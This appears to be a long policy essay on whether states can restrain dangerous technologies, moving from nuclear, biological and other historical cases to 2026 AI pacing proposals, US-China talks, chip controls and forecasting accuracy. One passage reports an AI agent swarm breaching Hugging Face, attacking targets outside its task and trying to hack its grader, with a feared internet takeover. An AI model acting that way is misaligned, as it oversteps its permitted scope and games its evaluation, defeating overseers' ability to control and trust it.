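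Promises made to a state that disarms can also fail. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for economic help and security assurances from several countries, including Russia. Russia attacked it in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine might not have been able to use the weapons, but other governments have surely noticed what happened.

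The great powers have kept their nuclear weapons. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 at the end of the Cold War, but SIPRI expects the decline to reverse. More than 100 countries have joined or are joining a 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has done so. Nuclear restraint has mostly consisted of countries without the bomb not acquiring it, under pressure from countries that have it.

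Even nuclear restraint could weaken before 2040. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and in May a review conference of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Tytti Erasto of SIPRI told DW that nuclear policy in Sweden and Finland has changed drastically since 2022. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a race between technologies that help states hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others find it, and AI could contribute to both.

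### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The most serious attempt to get the great powers to give up the bomb came in 1946, when only the United States had it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examine it for lessons about AI. (This is the same Allan Dafoe who argues that competition forces states through the doors that technology opens.)

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers to the State Department thought inspections alone could not prevent cheating. They wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead of the others if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

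Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and an early survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of its uranium supply and of its scientific progress, and would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to go ahead.

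Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and, within three months, destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had. Each country would punish its own violators. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

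Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. Whichever side disclosed or disarmed first would be at a disadvantage if the other then backed out. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Moscow considered vital. Many American officials also wanted the bomb to balance the large Soviet army and expected their monopoly to last for years.

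Soviet documents suggest that the details of the offer mattered less than they seemed to at the time. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Stalin agreed in November 1946 to propose permanent international inspection bodies. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and he wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from theirs. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. In the two-state race, a government that is sure its rival will race does best to race as well.

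Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They think it would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 or the two superpowers being equally strong. Yet by the mid-1960s the same two governments were working together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Neither had to give up anything it already had, and both would have been worse off in a world with 25 nuclear states.

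### Germs, lasers, clones and airliners

Many governments have promised to give up biological weapons, though the Soviet Union broke its promise on an enormous scale. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. American officials thought the weapons were slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear bombs, while poorer countries might find them a cheap alternative. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons.

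The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States said publicly from 1980 that it suspected a violation but did not restart its own programme, so it probably never thought it had given up much.

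Governments agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The weapons worked, a Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the American army had been developing its own. The International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned against them, and the idea of armies deliberately blinding people horrified the public. But armies gave up little, since a rifle can stop the same soldier. They can also still use lasers to guide bombs, measure distances or dazzle an enemy temporarily.

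Human reproductive cloning has looked possible since 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries have banned it, and nobody is known to have done it. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls an old forecast that somebody would clone a person anyway, probably in secret, because rich eccentrics wanted it. The technology was less attractive than forecast. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried the same with people would risk many miscarriages and sick children. Most infertile couples have better options. Public disgust and the law probably helped to stop human cloning, but there was little demand for it.

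The pause in genetic engineering is a better example of people holding back a technology they wanted. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create a dangerous microbe. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Governments relaxed the rules when the feared accidents did not happen. The pause lasted about seven months, and by 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to produce human insulin.

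Supersonic airliners failed mostly for commercial reasons. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and the Soviet model carried passengers for less than a year. Concorde, which Britain and France built together, flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. It burned a lot of fuel, and its sonic boom led the United States and other countries to ban supersonic flight over land. Protests and regulation further hurt a business that was already weak, while ordinary jets carried far more people at a much lower price.

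Japan is a doubtful example of a state giving up guns. Historians such as David Howell have found that it never did, although Maas lists a 250-year ban and Dafoe tells a similar story. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and farmers used large numbers of them to protect crops from boar and deer. The shoguns did control gunmaking, but after 1638 the country had no major war for more than two centuries, so its rulers had little reason to buy more guns or improve them. Japan is therefore an example of what happens to military technology without competition, and offers little evidence about whether a state can hold back while its rivals arm.

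### Whether restraint is commoner than it looks

Maas thinks people underestimate how often states have held back. His list includes a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, radiological "death dust", American programmes to control the weather in Vietnam, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. A weapon that nobody built leaves at most a file in an archive, so people remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed. When they do learn of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it could never have worked and the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

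Some of his cases show that the reasons for a delay may have little to do with the technology itself. England apparently went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because inventors and investors wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

But states abandoned many of these projects because they were costly or useless. A nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect its crew, and long-range missiles could do its job. No obvious target would have required Teller's bomb. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol engines, but the electric cars' batteries also stored too little energy for long journeys. He accepts that leaders sometimes dropped a technology because they thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion in only a few cases.

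The missing records don't prove him right either. An idea that engineers dropped because it was useless leaves as few traces as one that a government dropped because it was dangerous. People have probably abandoned many more technologies than historians know about, but nobody knows what share of them would have given a state an important advantage.

Barnett and colleagues list controls that failed. Catholic monarchies censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. In all three cases, people could copy what the government was trying to control without needing scarce materials. By contrast, a country that steals the design of an atomic bomb still needs plutonium or enriched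 uranium.

### Applying the determinists' test

The table rates each case on the size of the advantage, the lack of a substitute, and how hard it was to check what others were doing. The first two criteria make up Barnett and colleagues' test.

| Technology | Military value | Substitutes | Ease of verification | Who could build it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | No other weapon, but alliances for some | Fairly good for tests and large plants | A few dozen states | Limited in spread |
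| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Poor | Dozens of states | Limited in use, with secret violations |
| Blinding lasers | Low to moderate | Ordinary weapons | Poor for stocks, better for use | A few states at first | Stopped almost entirely |
| Human cloning | Almost none | Other fertility treatments | Poor | Many laboratories | Stopped so far |
| Recombinant DNA | Little at the time | Few | Poor, but scientists wanted to publish | A small scientific community | Delayed by months, then regulated |
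| Supersonic airliners | Little | Ordinary jets | Very easy | Three or four national programmes | Stopped in 2003 |
| Guns in Japan | Low in a long peace | Swords and bows | Fairly good | One government and its lords | Limited |

Among the technologies in the table, only nuclear weapons gave a very large military advantage and had no comparable alternative, and several states built them. The table therefore contains no case in which every capable state gave up a technology that passes the determinists' test. This is consistent with their claim that *somebody* will build such a technology, but the evidence is limited because only one technology in the table passes the test.

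The record gives much less support to Barnett and colleagues' stronger claim that any nation that declines AI will quickly fall far behind. Germany and Japan declined the bomb and became two of the world's largest economies. AI could be different because it would add directly to economic growth, which the bomb did not. But even when some country is bound to develop a technology, most others may still be able to decline it. In the case of nuclear weapons, this made a large difference to the world order, since a crisis among 25 nuclear states would be far harder to manage than one between two.

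States generally kept to limits on a technology when it was not worth much, when something else could do its job, or when powerful states had the means and motive to stop others. Good verification helped but was not always necessary. The bans on blinding lasers and human cloning have lasted with little inspection because few people are tempted to break them.

### How AI compares

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) objects to the comparison partly because AI's value to a state rises gradually. The table gives a rating for each feature.

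| Feature | AI | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | High, with no obvious limit | Against |
| Substitutes | Narrow or older systems for some uses, few for the most general ones | Mostly against |
| Verification | Large data centres are visible, but their purpose is not | Mixed |
| Number of actors | Few can train the best models, many can copy or run one | For at first, then against |
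| Commercial profit | Possible at almost every step | Strongly against |
| Visible harm | No disaster comparable to Hiroshima | Against, unless one happens |

AI's value rises gradually as it improves, which affects restraint in two opposite ways. Even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, but further bombs add little once the country can reliably retaliate. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI, so states could go on racing indefinitely. But a government that stops slightly short of its rival's AI loses only a little, unlike one that stops just short of a working bomb. Small acts of restraint should therefore be easier with AI, but negotiators will find it harder to agree on a limit that no state may exceed.

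The supply of chips is the most promising point of control, and Brundage thinks governments could track it. The most advanced chips come mostly from one company in Taiwan, which uses machines from a single Dutch firm. But AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips to China, and expects Chinese companies to replicate the technology in time. More efficient methods could also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. For some years, governments might be able to use chips to limit who trains the best systems, but this control would be weaker than their control over plutonium.

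Commercial profit is probably the biggest difference between AI and the technologies states have given up. Maas observes that states have found it easier to drop a technology that required a long series of steps, with an uncertain reward at the end and nothing to sell along the way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a weapons project must pass ten budget reviews and has a 10 per cent chance of cancellation at each. Its chance of surviving them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If every step earns money and the chance of cancellation falls to 1 per cent, the project survives about 90 per cent of the time. AI companies can sell each model to help pay for the next, so those who want to stop them cannot count on a sponsor losing patience.

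Profit can sometimes encourage restraint. Civil nuclear programmes made countries more dependent on foreign suppliers and gave them more to lose from sanctions. A country whose hospitals, banks and factories ran on foreign chips or AI services would be similarly vulnerable. The leading states could also offer reliable access to AI to smaller states that agreed not to build the most dangerous systems, much as the superpowers offered protection to allies that went without nuclear weapons. This could limit how many states have such systems, but it would not restrain the states making the offer.

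The remaining difficulty is that rules may take too long to develop. Robichaud estimates that strong rules against the spread of nuclear weapons took three decades to develop, and required shocks such as India's nuclear test. At that pace, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, similar rules for AI would arrive in 2052, well after 2040. Biologists organised their pause in months, but they were a small group who mostly knew one another and had not yet built an industry on the research.

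## Whether governments and companies can slow or steer AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the means to do what the biologists had done in 1974. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed it. The signatories wanted the option to slow down because each company and country is under competitive pressure not to do so alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

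### What the companies proposed

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had breached the security of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

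His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
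3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators from organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The evaluators would report incidents and examine both the finished models and how companies train them. Amodei wanted governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators too. The steps that would slow AI depended on other companies or on governments, and Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

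Other company heads supported Amodei in vaguer terms. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman also asked the US government to help coordinate a slowdown. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that Altman suggested Presidents Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

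The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that Amodei was trying to hold on to a vanishing lead over China. Amodei did promise that pacing could work without the United States losing its lead, a condition that would make it hard to persuade the Chinese government to accept the plan.

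### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Both governments rejected the idea within two days. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering".

The US and Chinese governments nevertheless held their first dialogue on AI that month, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then visited Washington for a summit that ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). But on 26 September both sides announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a further dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US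 agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes these as incremental steps at a summit without major breakthroughs.

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to use their AI dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

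Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake, though it would not slow AI down. If a swarm like OpenAI's attacked Chinese banks, Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered the attack. A quick warning that a company had lost control of its agents might prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on AI safety in general terms. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision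 to use nuclear weapons.

The two countries can easily accept the new commitment, but checking it is hard because neither can watch the other's command rooms. An officer who approves an AI system's list of targets in ten seconds still counts as involved. Bessent said the commitment had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

The competition continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

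China and the United States also disagree about who should write the rules. China wants the UN to be the main forum, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries shortly before the summit. When asked about the declaration, a Chinese spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive groups, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

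### A shelved model and a faster frontier

The clearest cases of restraint in 2026 came from the company OpenAI. In September it delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards and meet a cybersecurity threshold, according to Gibson. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests.

A leading company can therefore hold back a model in the middle of a race. Public pressure may have contributed to the decision. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic that month and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, in posts that spread widely. But a company that cared only about profit might also hold back a model whose failures could drive customers away or lead to lawsuits.

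A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to help build the next one, so delaying a release does not necessarily slow research.

AI companies kept releasing stronger models in October and November. Amodei had not promised to hold models back on his own, but three of the best-known people in the industry had supported a slowdown, and two months later there was no sign of one.

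American antitrust law is one obstacle, because it forbids companies from agreeing to restrict competition. The Associated Press reported in September that the industry leaders' support for a slowdown had led to an antitrust suit. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Congress could choose to remove this obstacle by changing the law.

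Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to slow or steer. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that they were about three months behind the best closed models.

A developer that slows down alone can gain only as much time as it is ahead of its nearest rival, unless it is willing to be overtaken. Suppose it is three months ahead and cuts its speed by half, while the rival continues as before. The rival draws level after six months, by which time the leader has delayed its own progress by three months. How sharply the leader slows down changes how soon the rival catches up, but not the length of the delay at that point.

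Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. With a three-month lead, the leading companies could not get that much time unless their followers cooperated. Their real lead may be longer, because they have stronger models that they have not released. Followers that train on the leaders' output would also slow down somewhat if the leaders did. But neither factor is likely to extend the three months to two years.

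### Stopping, slowing and changing who benefits

People who say that nobody can control AI often treat three aims as one. Stopping AI means that nobody ever builds systems beyond some level. Slowing it means the same systems arrive later. Changing who benefits means changing who owns the systems, who may use them and on what terms, perhaps without delaying them.

Stopping AI has the least support. Amodei ruled out a halt, and the governments of the two leading countries rejected even a slowdown. The events of 2026 do not show that stopping AI is impossible, because nobody has seriously tried. However, a permanent halt would need the consent of every state able to build the technology.

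A company can delay a product, but nobody has yet slowed the field as a whole. This is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because the proposals were less than three months old in early December, and strong rules against the spread of nuclear weapons took decades to establish. American policy may also change, since Trump's party lost the midterm elections in November and his term ends in January 2029, eleven years before 2040.

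Governments have much more influence over who benefits. Washington decides which American AI chips China can buy, and the most advanced one it licenses for sale there is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called a second-tier chip. A different president might let China buy the best chips, or none. Companies also influence who benefits when they decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once the weights are published, small countries and businesses can run the model without anyone's permission, and no government can take it back.

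### Controlling chips, licensing and setting thresholds

Because advanced chips are scarce, governments can delay a rival by limiting its access to them, but they cannot stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two thirds every year. A country with a fifth as many chips as its rival would then take about a year and a half to match the rival's current best result (ln 5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.5).

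The main objection is that controls encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to make their own, but that they were probably many years behind. Amodei made a similar argument in January, saying that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that those years would probably be the critical ones (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is a good reply if AI settles the balance of power by about 2030, but China has time to catch up if it takes until 2040. In either case, controls on one country change who leads more than they slow progress at the frontier.

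Under a licensing system, a government would require its own companies to get a permit before training or releasing any model above a certain level of capability, much as a drug company needs approval for a medicine. The regulator could withhold the permit until the model's safeguards passed their tests, and could attach conditions about who benefits, such as cheap access for hospitals.

Governments may act too slowly to steer AI. Amodei describes political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and a law written around the methods of 2026 could be obsolete before it took effect. But a legislature can pass a short law that requires developers to get a licence and let an agency update the tests for it every few months. The agency would have few companies to watch, because few can train the best models. It would have no power over foreign developers, though, so licensing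 alone could slow one country's developers without slowing AI development overall.

Companies could also agree in advance on shared thresholds. If any of their models passed a certain test, for instance by breaking into a well-defended network unaided, every company would hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards. No company would then fall behind the others by being careful. OpenAI already applies its own threshold for cybersecurity, which contributed to the delay of its Astra model.

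But competitors who agree to hold back products look like a cartel, and sometimes they are one. The best reply is that the government should set the threshold, so that companies are obeying a rule instead of making a private deal. This would also answer Karpf's complaint about self-regulation. Guidance from regulators could probably protect private agreements about safety tests. An agreement to improve models more slowly would be harder to defend because it restricts what customers can buy.

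### Verifying a deal and getting China to accept one

All these measures depend on knowing what developers are doing. If a company allows it, embedded evaluators can check this from the inside, much as bank supervisors do. States could check on each other by having inspectors count chips and monitor large data centres.

A state could still hide a project, and China is unlikely to admit American inspectors to laboratories that do military work. But imperfect inspection can still be useful. If inspectors had a one in five chance of finding a secret project each month, they would find it within a year 93 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹²). That would deter a government whose project needed two years, but not one that expected to win in three months. Verification becomes less useful as AI development gets faster, which is an argument for setting it up early.

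The remaining problem is getting China to want a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. If China expected to lose access to chips and other goods by racing, it might prefer to hold back, as long as the United States did too.

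The terms of a deal matter as much as the threat. Suppose again that AI doubles in capability every year, so that a six-month lead gives the United States systems about 1.4 times as capable as China's. A "speed limit", which Amodei has called for, would preserve that lead. If it halved both countries' pace, the ratio would stay at 1.4, and China would need twelve months instead of six to reach the present American level. A ceiling on capability would give up the lead, because the Americans would stop when they reached it and China would catch up some months later. A workable deal would probably have to combine the two, for example with a ceiling that rises as safety research advances.

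China could also retaliate. It answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Defenders of the threat can reply that China's ability to retaliate might help, because an agreement is easier to keep if each side can punish the other for cheating. In the two-state race with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, each state gains 3 by racing while the other holds back, so each would have to expect a penalty of more than 3 to be deterred from racing.

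A more serious difficulty is that a threat to restrict chips gives China a reason to agree only if the United States will ease the restrictions once China complies. Washington tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead whatever the two sides agree about military AI. If Beijing expects the controls to continue regardless, it has little to gain from a deal. The more the United States uses chip controls to stay ahead, the less it can offer access to chips in exchange for mutual restraint.

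### What would count for each view

So far, the rivalry view fits the record best on the pace of AI. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel and on human involvement in military decisions, neither of which reduces either country's chance of winning, but they rejected the one proposal that might have done so. The view that people and institutions decide fits the record on who gets chips and who may use AI for what purposes.

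The view that technology follows a fixed path and the view that rivalry drives it both predict continued rapid progress, so such progress would not show which is right. A better test is whether governments can restrict uses of AI that give a state no advantage over its rivals, such as chatbot companions for children. If they restrict those successfully but exempt anything of military or economic value, then rivalry is what limits their control over AI. The table lists other observations that could distinguish the four views by about 2030.

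| View | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Technology follows a fixed path | The leading companies slow down, and others reach the same results within months | A slowdown delays the best systems by several years and nobody else builds them |
| Rivalry leaves little choice | Governments sign limits, then break them when they see a chance to lead | Rivals accept intrusive inspections although each still thinks it could win |
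| People and institutions decide | Countries with equally good AI keep very different rules about who owns and controls it | Those differences disappear as countries copy whoever adopts AI fastest |
| The future is open but may soon be fixed | The leader's advantage grows from months to years, and controls that used to work stop working | Followers keep catching up, and new governments keep reversing old decisions |

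The gap between open-weight and closed models is a convenient measure for the last row. If AI that improves AI lets a small lead grow, the gap should start to widen, although a leader could hide this by keeping its best systems secret.

Some evidence may come sooner, because Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Naming the people who will answer the incident channel would be useful but easy. A limit on something that either country wants to build would be much better evidence that the two governments can choose to slow down.

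## How far ahead world politics and AI can be forecast

Observations like these are a fair test of a view only if its supporters say in advance what they expect. A forecast gives a probability for a stated outcome by a stated date, such as "There is a 90 per cent chance that the United States and China will sign a treaty limiting AI by the end of 2030". "China will shape the coming order" is not a forecast, because in 2040 people could still argue about whether it had come true.

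Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score:

score = (*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The treaty forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the two countries sign and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if they don't. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. If the treaty really had a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 70 per cent would score 0.21 on average. The forecast of 90 per cent would average 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50 per cent.

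### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran small forecasting tournaments between 1984 and 2003 and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The 284 participants included government officials, professors and journalists, and they made about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, Tetlock recalls that the participants were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolations from the past. The experts who appeared most in the news media tended to do worse than less famous ones.

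Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reads the book as showing that experts are bad forecasters but other people are worse. The common conclusion that experts know nothing about the future therefore goes too far. Most of the questions also concerned the next five years or less, so the main results could not show whether longer forecasts were hopeless.

A larger tournament, which an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, showed that some people forecast much better than others. Five teams answered hundreds of questions, and the winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, whose best participants became known as superforecasters. But *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts, explains that the questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year away. One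 was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Skill at such questions may not help much in forecasting 2040.

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few questions about the following 25 years, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. A group of 34 did the same in 1997 and also forecast changes to national borders.

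Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly but do sometimes change. Over 25 years, 12 per cent of the events in the nuclear questions occurred, as did 23 per cent of those in the border questions.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted it better than other forecasters did. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, averaged 0.034 across the three periods, compared with 0.057 for the others. On 25-year forecasts the specialists scored about 0.05, while someone who had ruled out every change would have scored 0.12. Both groups overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, as President Kennedy had in 1963, but the specialists overestimated it less.

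Borders were harder to forecast than nuclear weapons, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as forecasts looked further ahead. Specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092 (lower is better), so expertise made no clear difference. At 25 years both groups scored about 0.15, which is still better than the 0.23 someone would have got by ruling out every change.

The study was small, with only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. Sceptics of long-range forecasting could object that the questions were easy and the period was calm. Tetlock and colleagues accept much of this, but found that the specialists kept their advantage when only the hard cases counted, such as Pakistan, North Korea and Iran.

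Another way to grade the forecasts is to pair a country that became a nuclear power with one that did not, and check which had received the higher probability. Guessing would rank about half of these pairs correctly. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, reports that the specialists' 25-year forecasts ranked about 97 per cent of them correctly, and the other forecasters' ranked 89 per cent correctly.

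The year 2040 is fourteen years away, well within the range of this study, so a specialist's forecast of which countries will then have nuclear weapons deserves some trust. But Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to decline faster when events of a given kind suddenly become more common, and AI could cause several such increases. A single disaster can also spoil a good forecasting record. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war an 11 per cent chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18 per cent. The specialists scored better because no war happened, but they would have scored worse if one had.

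### How forecasts about AI have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. AI had improved much faster than most participants expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

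| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent earns a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible.

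Participants were too cautious about some technologies and too optimistic about others. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Adding a few years of progress to every forecast would therefore not have corrected the errors.

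Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, they did not beat rules that predicted no change or continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The people who did best on these short-term questions did not have noticeably different views from the others about the risks to humanity by 2100, so their record gives little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to believe.

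Forecasts about AI can go out of date within months. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to solve unfamiliar environments. People could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1 per cent. By November, the foundation had verified scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A forecast in March that AI would lack this kind of reasoning for years would have been wrong by November.

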